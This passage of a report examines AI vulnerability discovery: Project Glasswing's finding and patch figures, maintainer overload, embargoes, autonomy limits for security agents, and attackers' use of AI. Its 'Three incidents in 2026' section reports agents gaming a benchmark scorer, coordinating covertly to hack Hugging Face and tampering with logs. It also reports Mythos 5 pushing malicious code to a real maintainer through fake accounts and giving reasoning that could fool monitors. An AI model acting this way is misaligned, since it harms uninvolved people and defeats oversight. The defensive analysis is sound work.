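The best records of this process come from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public for fear of misuse. About 50 organizations took part at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced some 150 more in June. The partners search their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects and had covered more than 1,000 by May. It also publishes a dashboard showing what happens to the findings (Anthropic, 2026).

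| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

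A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet, so the first row is not a count of vulnerabilities. Six security firms check the candidates, starting with those that look most serious. By May, the firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 90.6% of these were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

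The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it has held back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Most reports now skip the review, often because maintainers have asked for the raw findings.

### Why so few patches

As of May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. First, it was still early in the disclosure window, the period in which a finder keeps a flaw private so that maintainers can fix it. The window usually lasts 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Second, Anthropic thought its count missed some patches, since maintainers may fix a flaw without announcing it. Third, it was adding reports to an already overloaded system, which it acknowledged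 was "a genuine problem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The first reason looks weak given the later figures. By late August, every report in the May count was at least 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for those 1,596 reports, more than half of the reports would still have no patch, though some of those may have turned out to be duplicates.

The third reason has better support. In May, Anthropic also reported on Claude Security, a product that companies use to scan their own code. In three weeks, its customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to staffing, since a company can assign employees to fix its own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla, which also repairs its own product, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of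 Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average can't include flaws that are still unpatched.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls it weird that almost none of the flaws in the May figures had a patch and writes that there is "something fishy about the data". His main complaint is that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it.

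Anthropic has partly addressed this with a public ledger. It first posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, then publishes the details when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the details have not changed. Until the details are published, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of the findings. The low patch count alone is not a sign that the findings are false, because overloaded maintainers would produce much the same count.

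### A queue of about four years

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has checked the ledger several times. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found in September that the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and that 9.8% of Anthropic's 26,153 candidates had reached a maintainer. That is about 2,560 reports in five months, or just over 500 a month. At that rate, reporting the other 23,600 would take almost four years, even if Claude found nothing new.

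Reporting has since sped up. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports by early November, about 2,500 more than in September. But Claude models had produced nearly 12,000 new candidates in the meantime, so the queue grew to about 32,900. At the faster rate, clearing the queue would take just over two years, again assuming no new candidates.

Much of the queue may not need a fix of its own, because Anthropic has marked over a fifth of the ledger's entries as duplicates of its other findings, and some candidates will turn out not to be real flaws.

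Faster triage alone would not help users much, because patching is also slow. Between May and November, the dashboard's count of patches rose by about 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws Anthropic has already reported.

### Disputes over the count

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed in November, only 15 more than in September, while duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic had withdrawn another 419 findings. VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates to get a fix rate of 0.6%. That measure is too harsh, since maintainers cannot fix flaws nobody has reported to them. According to the dashboard, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

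The dashboard shows 629 patches, but the ledger lists only 217. The delay before Anthropic reveals a finding may explain part of the gap, but Garrity suspects that the ledger was compiled with AI and poorly checked. VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is missing many fixes.

VulnCheck also doubts the claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, given the many duplicates and withdrawals. The definition of a true positive resolves part of this doubt. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive if a security firm confirms the bug, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. This is a reasonable way to test the model's ability to find bugs, but it overstates how many reports are useful to a maintainer.

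Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how much the two can differ. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still to assess. These results don't directly contradict the 94.2%, since they came from a service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl is also one of the most closely examined programs in the world, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find.

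Claude and the maintainers also disagreed about severity. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of cases. Maintainers know how people use their program and which parts an attacker can reach, so their lower ratings are probably the better guide to risk.

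VulnCheck points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. This is weak evidence that the others were harmless, because if defenders find and fix flaws before attackers learn of them, few of those flaws will be used in an attack.

### The maintainers' workload

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) estimates that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week to review, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once, he says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). In *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, Evans (2026) also describes record use of GitHub's private channel for reporting flaws.

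At first the main problem was the reports' poor quality. Stenberg ended curl's rewards for bug reports early in 2026 because so many were AI-written nonsense. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) shows one that described a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. The reports kept coming and got much better. They are now mostly accurate about the code but often wrong about whether a bug matters for security. Stenberg says each takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

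*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that messages to the OpenSSL team's security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. At four hours each, near the low end of Stenberg's range, 70 messages would take 280 hours a month, close to two full-time jobs.

Duplicates waste much of this time. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Anthropic also found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. Three of its totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, fell between October and November after this discovery.

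Long queues produce duplicates as well. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them.

### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have tried sending maintainers fewer, better reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot, Codename MDASH, that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

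商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial covering six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out how to fix it, spending about two days on each project. Nobody contacted the maintainers until this work was done.

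By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes before repairs could start, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

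The comparison with Glasswing makes MDASH look somewhat better than it should. All six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund, so they were probably better prepared than most, and the results come from the companies that ran the pilot. The pilot would also be hard to expand, because the same team would need more than five years to spend two days on each of the 680 projects in Anthropic's November count.

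Only 14 of the 55 fixes had appeared in an official release by mid-November. The other 41 were in the projects' code but not yet in the versions most people install.

### Fixes that never reach a release

Some fixes stay in that position indefinitely. Developers usually work on a main branch, the newest version of the code, and keep separate branches for the releases people use. When they fix a flaw on the main branch, someone has to copy the change to every release the project still supports. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) interviews a researcher at Orca Security who found that maintainers of many well-known projects had missed this step.

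In most of the cases Nisimi saw, the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The change descriptions often included a security advisory number, which made the most serious cases easy to find. He blames the missed backports on how projects organize their work. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, so backporting fixes to those versions is largely manual. Small teams concentrate on new features. Some projects have a label that is supposed to start an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails.

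A missing backport is particularly dangerous because the repair is public, but even users who have installed every available update still have the flaw. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the main branch with the latest release.

Nisimi scanned public projects for such gaps and says the results are "in the thousands". He does not say how many he has confirmed, so that figure is better read as a count of possible gaps. But the method needs no unusual skill or access, so others can repeat it. A defender could run the same comparison routinely and send maintainers a fix they have already written and approved for another branch.

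Linux distributions have a similar problem with the many programs they package. The giflib flaw that remained in some Debian releases is an example.

### Embargoes and public clues

After someone privately reports a flaw, everyone involved is supposed to keep it secret until a fix is released. This embargo gives maintainers time to prepare the fix, but secrecy is hard to keep in a project that does its work in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. He concludes that embargoes now protect users less and that projects need to patch and release faster.

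An agent might need very little to find a flaw from its fix, as the password program described earlier shows. Suppose the program's maintainer publishes a change that enlarges the buffer from eight bytes to nine, without mentioning security. An agent that examines every new change could notice it, look for the code that writes to the buffer, and try a longer password on the last release. People could always do this, but few had the patience to read thousands of changes in search of a disguised fix.

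Secrecy also protects less when several people are likely to find the same flaw. The duplicates Torvalds described and the 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic's report are evidence that this happens often. If independent researchers using the same tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers can probably find some of them too, even without a hint about where to look.

These are good reasons to shorten embargoes. Anthropic plans to do so in January 2027, when it will apply a 30-day disclosure period to high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

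Maintainers who cannot keep up with a 90-day disclosure window will find a 30-day one even harder to meet. A deadline may lead them to prioritize a serious flaw, but it doesn't give them more working hours. If the details are published before a fix is ready, attackers learn about the flaw while users have no update to install. A shorter window is therefore safest for projects that have staff on call or receive a sound patch with the report, and it could easily make matters worse for a neglected library with one volunteer.

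### Who supplies fixes and money

Several companies now offer maintainers more than reports. Anthropic opened its free OSS Scanner in October 2026. Maintainers who request a scan get reports with proposed fixes, but they also have to do the triage (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Anthropic said it changed its approach because it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

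VulnCheck objects that the scanner shifts this work to the people Glasswing was meant to help. Curl's 19 rejected reports support the objection. But maintainers choose when to request a scan, so unlike with unsolicited reports, they can wait until they have time to deal with the results.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet sends projects proposed code changes. This saves maintainers some writing, but they still have to review each change, and AI-written patches are often incomplete. Stenberg says writing the fix is usually the quick part. Programs that pay for experienced reviewers, or send people who can take over triage, as in MDASH, address the slower part.

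Organizations are starting to fund this work. Anthropic has formed a partnership with OpenSSF's Alpha-Omega project to help maintainers process reports. IBM and Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May with $5 billion in backing. Its stated mission is to serve Red Hat's business customers, so it may do less for software they don't use. Chainguard, which supplies secured open-source software, started a project called Athena in June. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". The Linux Foundation and a group of financial firms have their own initiatives.

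The US government is planning a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports under a program named Gold Eagle. It could merge duplicate reports before they reach maintainers, which would be especially useful for projects like the Linux kernel. All these efforts date from mid-2026, so it is too early to tell how many fixes they will add.

### How long users take to install fixes

Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not show how many people have installed them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the financial services company Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Owners have the most reason to patch these flaws quickly, so other flaws probably take longer. If a maintainer fixed a flaw in two weeks and owners took three months to install the fix, installing it would take about six times as long as producing it.

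In a survey of 308 people who work on software security, the most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%), according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Both are sensible reasons. A hospital that installs an untested update may lose a system it needs that day, while attackers may never exploit the flaw if it is left unpatched.

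Putting someone in charge of AI-related threats seems to help teams fix flaws sooner. Among teams with a dedicated person or group for these threats, 43% fixed most new security alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. The role may not cause the whole difference, because teams that can afford it may be better organized in other ways. The article's author runs ActiveState, a sponsor of the survey.

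Meanwhile, AI is increasing the number of updates. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its monthly batches to keep growing for some time. In the survey, 83% of respondents were concerned about the extra maintenance, but only 44% felt prepared for it. Sixty percent also said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their software, each of which needs its own updates.

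Maintainers can make updates less risky to install. Curl's developers keep its interface stable so that users can always move to the newest version without changing their own programs. Users then have less to test, and the developers can put a security fix in the next release instead of preparing it separately for many old ones. Most owners of home routers, however, never check for updates, so a fix for dnsmasq may never reach a router unless its manufacturer supports the model and installs updates automatically.

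## How much autonomy preventive tools need

Most of the delay between finding a flaw and repairing the affected machines is spent waiting for people to triage the report, review the patch and install the update. AI systems could shorten this delay by doing more of the work without human approval. The risk depends on which kinds of autonomy they get, and a tool can have a lot of one kind and very little of another.

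### Four parts of autonomy

A tool's autonomy depends on who chooses its next step, what it may run, what it can access and who accepts the result. The first four rows of the table describe existing tools, and the last describes the unattended merging that Tim Jarrett of Veracode considers premature.

| Tool | Who chooses the next step | What it may run | What it can reach | Who accepts the result |
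|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that translates one symbol (IDEAS) | Ordinary software | Nothing | The text in its prompt | The compiler and any tests, then a developer |
| Harness generator (OSS-Fuzz-Gen) | A fixed cycle, with suggestions from agents | A compiler, a fuzzer and a debugger | One project's code, in a container | Automatic checks, then a person for any reported bug |
| Test-writing agent (Intel) | The model | One library and the tests it writes | An isolated environment | Developers, with the help of a coverage count |
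| Bug-hunting agent (Naptime) | The model | Python scripts and the program under a debugger | The program's source code | Software that reruns the crash, then a person |
| Pipeline that merges patches unattended | Software or a model | The build, the tests and the exploit | The project's live code | Automatic checks alone |

The bug-hunting agent has far more choice about what to do than the merging pipeline, which may follow a rigid script. But the pipeline can do more harm, because a bad patch can reach users before anyone has read it, while the agent's usual mistake is a false report that wastes a few hours of somebody's time.

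### Why prevention suits bounded services

Drexler defines a service as work with limits on its results, resources and time, and preventive work fits that definition better than most security work. It can usually wait for review, machines can check much of the output, and the tool needs only a copy of the defender's own code. A system that strikes back at attackers, by contrast, has to enter other people's computers, where a mistake may harm a bystander.

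Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security company Mandiant, explains that agents do best at automatic checking when the answer is "crash or no crash", as it often is for memory errors. A flaw that lets one customer see another's records gives no such signal, and whether the access is wrong may depend on rules the company never wrote down. When an attack fails, the agent cannot tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the attack was badly made. A badly made attack may even crash an unrelated process, leading the agent to report success.

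Waiting for review also becomes riskier once a fix is visible in a public project.

### The case for freer agents

Finding flaws is harder to script than translating code. IDEAS can plan the order of its work before it calls the model, but a bug-finding agent has to choose each experiment based on the results of the last. Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw after a test needed a missing extension and the agent looked for a substitute. Nobody could have scripted those steps in advance. The systems in DARPA's final ran for days without human help.

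An agent can choose its own steps for a long time and still work within limits. Naptime gives its model only four tools and ends the attempt when the model submits an input for checking or gives up. Mantis gives its agents some freedom within a fixed series of stages. Both systems limit what the agents can access and what counts as a result, and these limits matter more for safety than prescribing every step.

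Speed is a stronger argument for removing people. Czarniak says language models can produce findings much faster than engineers can triage them, and Project Glasswing's growing queue supports this. The guide's solution is to automate only the rejection of reports. The agent must supply a test program that demonstrates the flaw, and software runs it in a sandbox and discards the report if the test fails. An engineer reviews the remaining reports to see whether an attacker could reach the flaw and gain anything from it. This saves engineers a lot of reading but discards real flaws when the agent's test is faulty.

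Merging patches without review would often save less time than it seems. According to Anthropic's and Moody's figures, owners take about six times as long to install a fix as maintainers take to produce it. If maintainers took no time, the total time to produce and install a fix would fall from about 15 weeks to 13.

Merging AI-written patches without human review would help more with the thousands of reported flaws that still have no patch. In a neglected project, the alternative may be no patch at all. But in the stricter studies of AI-written patches, between a fifth and three quarters of attempted repairs failed, so merging them without review would need much better checks than most projects have.

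Mandiant does not recommend giving a model full autonomy even during an attack, when seconds can matter. Czarniak suggests using AI to speed up triage and recommend policies, and using pre-tested procedures with fixed logic to contain the intruder. Defenders can therefore automate a quick response without letting a model decide what to do.

### What extra freedom adds to results

Few experiments have varied only a tool's autonomy, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The clearest gain comes from letting a model run code. GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher with Naptime's tools than without them, although it could also reason at greater length. Longer runs helped it less than new attempts did.

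Letting an agent edit more of the program helps when a change affects many functions. With this broader access, ENCRUST's agent replaced most of the global variables that the function-by-function stage had left unchanged. It also allowed Reboot's agents to restructure whole interpreters, though they sometimes needed a person's help.

Autonomy can also make results worse. When the coding agent Codex tried to speed up translated programs without PerfR's rules, it changed the output of some tasks.

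Internet access has the most doubtful benefit. FuzzAgent uses it to find build instructions, which can be useful. GPT-5.5 solved more of SEC-bench Pro's kernel tasks online than offline, but the online grading was more lenient and the model sometimes opened the published fix. An undiscovered flaw has no published fix, so part of the gain would disappear in real use.

### Three incidents in 2026

Three disclosures from 2026 describe AI systems that went far beyond narrow assignments. All three concern tests or internal use, and none involves a service for hardening software.

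In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to exploit flaws in given programs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked on every task. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board, which agents used to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Agents also spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way.

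That same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an exercise in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic includes in its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

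In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to manipulate other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. AISI also had not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

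The third disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers several smaller cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide that mentioned a sighting it could not have made. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

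### A narrow task for a general model

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) says that OpenAI's incident and three earlier ones at Anthropic suggest the models stayed focused on completing their evaluations, which is somewhat reassuring to anyone worried about agents with independent goals. But it also means that a narrow goal does not restrict the methods a model uses to reach it. A general model with internet access can treat a stranger's software project as a step toward finishing its exercise.

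Telling the model where to stop helps, but it doesn't always work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. An instruction in the original prompt might work better, but a 12% failure rate would be far too high for a service that runs thousands of jobs.

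Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments. For example, it treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Such arguments make monitoring harder. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

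Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates are not all evidence of restraint. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if doing so were easier. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their behavior was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that its tool results were fake.

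These results apply only partly to software hardening. The evaluators told the models to attack a target, and a model that translates C into Rust has none. A bug-hunting agent is closer to the test conditions, since it tries to trigger flaws and often works on code where it cannot find any. Its task may be as impossible as AISI's exercise, so it needs an acceptable way to fail, such as Naptime's option to give up. The choice of model also matters, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only for defensive work through Project Glasswing, and without the safety classifiers built into the general release, Fable 5. However, AISI said its test conditions did not reflect how customers use the model.

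The Hugging Face case illustrates a risk with automatic checks. Comparing independent attempts and having one system check another, as Drexler proposed, are both much weaker if the agents can communicate or alter the records the checker uses. Giving each agent its own sandbox is not enough if they can all reach a shared service.

Evaluators can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier tests in which the evaluators told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of these incidents, which dated from January and which the company did not find until August. A defender should therefore test that the sandbox blocks outside connections before starting the agent. UK AISI's *Investigating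 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### Mandiant's limits for security agents

Czarniak recommends similar limits for companies that use agents to find and repair flaws:

- Run each agent in an isolated container without special privileges, and test it on synthetic data instead of customers' records.
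- Give it its own identity, tied to a responsible person, with credentials that expire quickly and work only for the repository and branch under review.
- Let it propose changes but not merge them. Software reruns the exploit and the project's tests on each proposal, and an engineer reviews it before merging.
- Limit its running time and number of attempts. An agent trying to prove a flaw may otherwise keep rewriting a failed test until it has used up the budget.
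- Keep a record of which model proposed each fix, the test results and the engineer who approved it.

Mandiant gives no measurements of how well these rules work. The credential restriction covers only the access that a company gives the agent, but Mythos 5 created its own accounts. A hardening service should therefore block outside connections by default, as Mantis does when it tries to reproduce a flaw.

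Most tools in the autonomy table could follow these rules with little loss. IDEAS already gives its model nothing to run, and Intel's test-writing agent already works in isolation. FuzzAgent would need someone to download its build instructions beforehand. Only the unattended merging pipeline cannot follow the rules, because they require a person to review every patch. Czarniak expects this to leave security engineers with no less work, but they would spend less time hunting for flaws and more time checking whether the agents' evidence shows a risk worth fixing.

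## How attackers use the same capabilities

Mandiant's limits are meant for companies that work on their own code. Attackers can run the same kinds of agents without a sandbox or an engineer's approval. They also need only one flaw they can exploit, while a maintainer has to deal with every flaw in a program.

### Unknown flaws and published patches

An AI agent can help an attacker find a zero-day much as Big Sleep or Mantis finds flaws for defenders. False reports take up much of maintainers' time but are little trouble for attackers, who can drop any exploit that fails. However, the search may use a lot of computing power and find nothing.

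An agent can also help an attacker work back from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, as with the enlarged password buffer described earlier. This is usually easier than finding a new flaw, because the model has to explain a few changed lines instead of searching millions. The exploit works only on unpatched machines, but many owners take months to install a patch. According to IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026), attackers have long automated patch analysis, and AI makes it faster.

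### A zero-day exploit probably made with AI

On May 11, 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Python script that bypasses two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Google did not name the tool or the criminals, who were planning to attack many victims at once.

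The script worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error in which the developer had hard-coded an exception for something the program should not have trusted. Rust would not have prevented this, and a fuzzer watching for crashes would have missed it. Google says language models are good at finding such contradictions between what a developer intended and what the code allows.

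The published evidence for AI's role comes from the script, which contained many tutorial-style explanations, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Google concluded with high confidence that a model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence that a model helped write the exploit is stronger, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the script. Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini.

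Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they released a patch. The Next Web reported that this prevented the planned attack, but Google says only that it "may have prevented" the exploit's use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably also interfered with the exploit. Google had previously stopped a zero-day, CVE-2025-6965 in SQLite, but had not reported any sign that those attackers used AI. Adrian Sanabria of IANS doubts that the May case was the first.

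### Disclosures doubled, but attacks remain rare

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published in September 2026, examines the flaws disclosed and exploited from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

Part of this growth comes from projects that now assign CVE numbers automatically. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 5,000 of the entries from those eight months mention the Linux kernel, and that Google saw attackers use none of them as a zero-day. However, the number of flaws Google rates as high risk grew faster than the total, from 131 in January to 350 in August.

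Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, or about one in 431, according to Markovic. That share will probably rise, since attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, and Google can count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

| Exploited flaws | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
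| Rated high risk by Google | 28 | 75 |

Subtracting the zero-days from the monthly averages leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and about 7 in 2026. Most of the increase was therefore in flaws that were already public, although August had an unusually high 22 zero-days. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to analyze patches and published exploit code. This is plausible, but the totals do not show which tools attackers used.

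The same study found that half of AI-discovered flaws can let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others, but the shares rated high risk were almost equal, at 4% and 3%. Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their tools. The sample is incomplete because CVE entries have no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix flaws without requesting a CVE number.

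Attackers have already exploited at least one flaw that an AI agent found for defenders. Hacktron AI discovered CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The flaw let attackers run commands without logging in. BeyondTrust released a fix in early February. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners.

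This case shows how quickly attackers can act on a disclosed flaw, but not that AI helped them. According to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), Google describes the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

### A framework that attacks without approval

Google's next quarterly report, published on November 16, contains more direct evidence that attackers use AI to exploit patched flaws. It describes a framework called exploit_agent, which monitors popular web applications and compares the code before and after each announced patch. When the framework identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it without waiting for a person. Two months earlier, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets.

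Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the framework was on an exposed server the attackers used to prepare their operations. It was connected to several leading AI models and others that ran locally. The server also held data taken from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are hidden programs that give an intruder control of a website. One script removed web shells left by rival attackers.

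*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. Comments are fairly weak evidence of who was responsible, since anyone can copy or fake them. The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

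The stolen data is good evidence that the operation got into real systems. But Otto and Riley don't report how many victims there were or how often the exploits worked, so it is hard to judge how effective the framework was. People still had to build the framework, connect the models to it and start it running.

### Real attacks and researchers' tests

In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print servers and used them as zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers, including some at the company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Their tests showed that skilled people could use AI to write such exploits, but not that attackers had done so.

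Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations. In one case, they gained administrator control of a victim's network within minutes. The security company GreyNoise tracked the campaign, and Riley reports that the attackers are believed to have used language models to write their exploits, though this is an inference.

Attackers also use AI for separate steps of an intrusion. Google saw one attacker use CAIRN, a framework for coordinating several AI agents, against the US aerospace sector, and another use a customized AI platform to scan organizations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who had a DeepSeek model find targets, obtain exploit tools and start attacks on its own. The attacker also exploited systems by hand, and that manual work caused the confirmed damage.

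Benchmark results are further removed from real attacks. An attacker who could trigger a flaw, as agents do in SEC-bench Pro, would still have to use it to take control of someone else's machine, which often means getting past other defenses.

### Why the mean time to exploit is minus seven days

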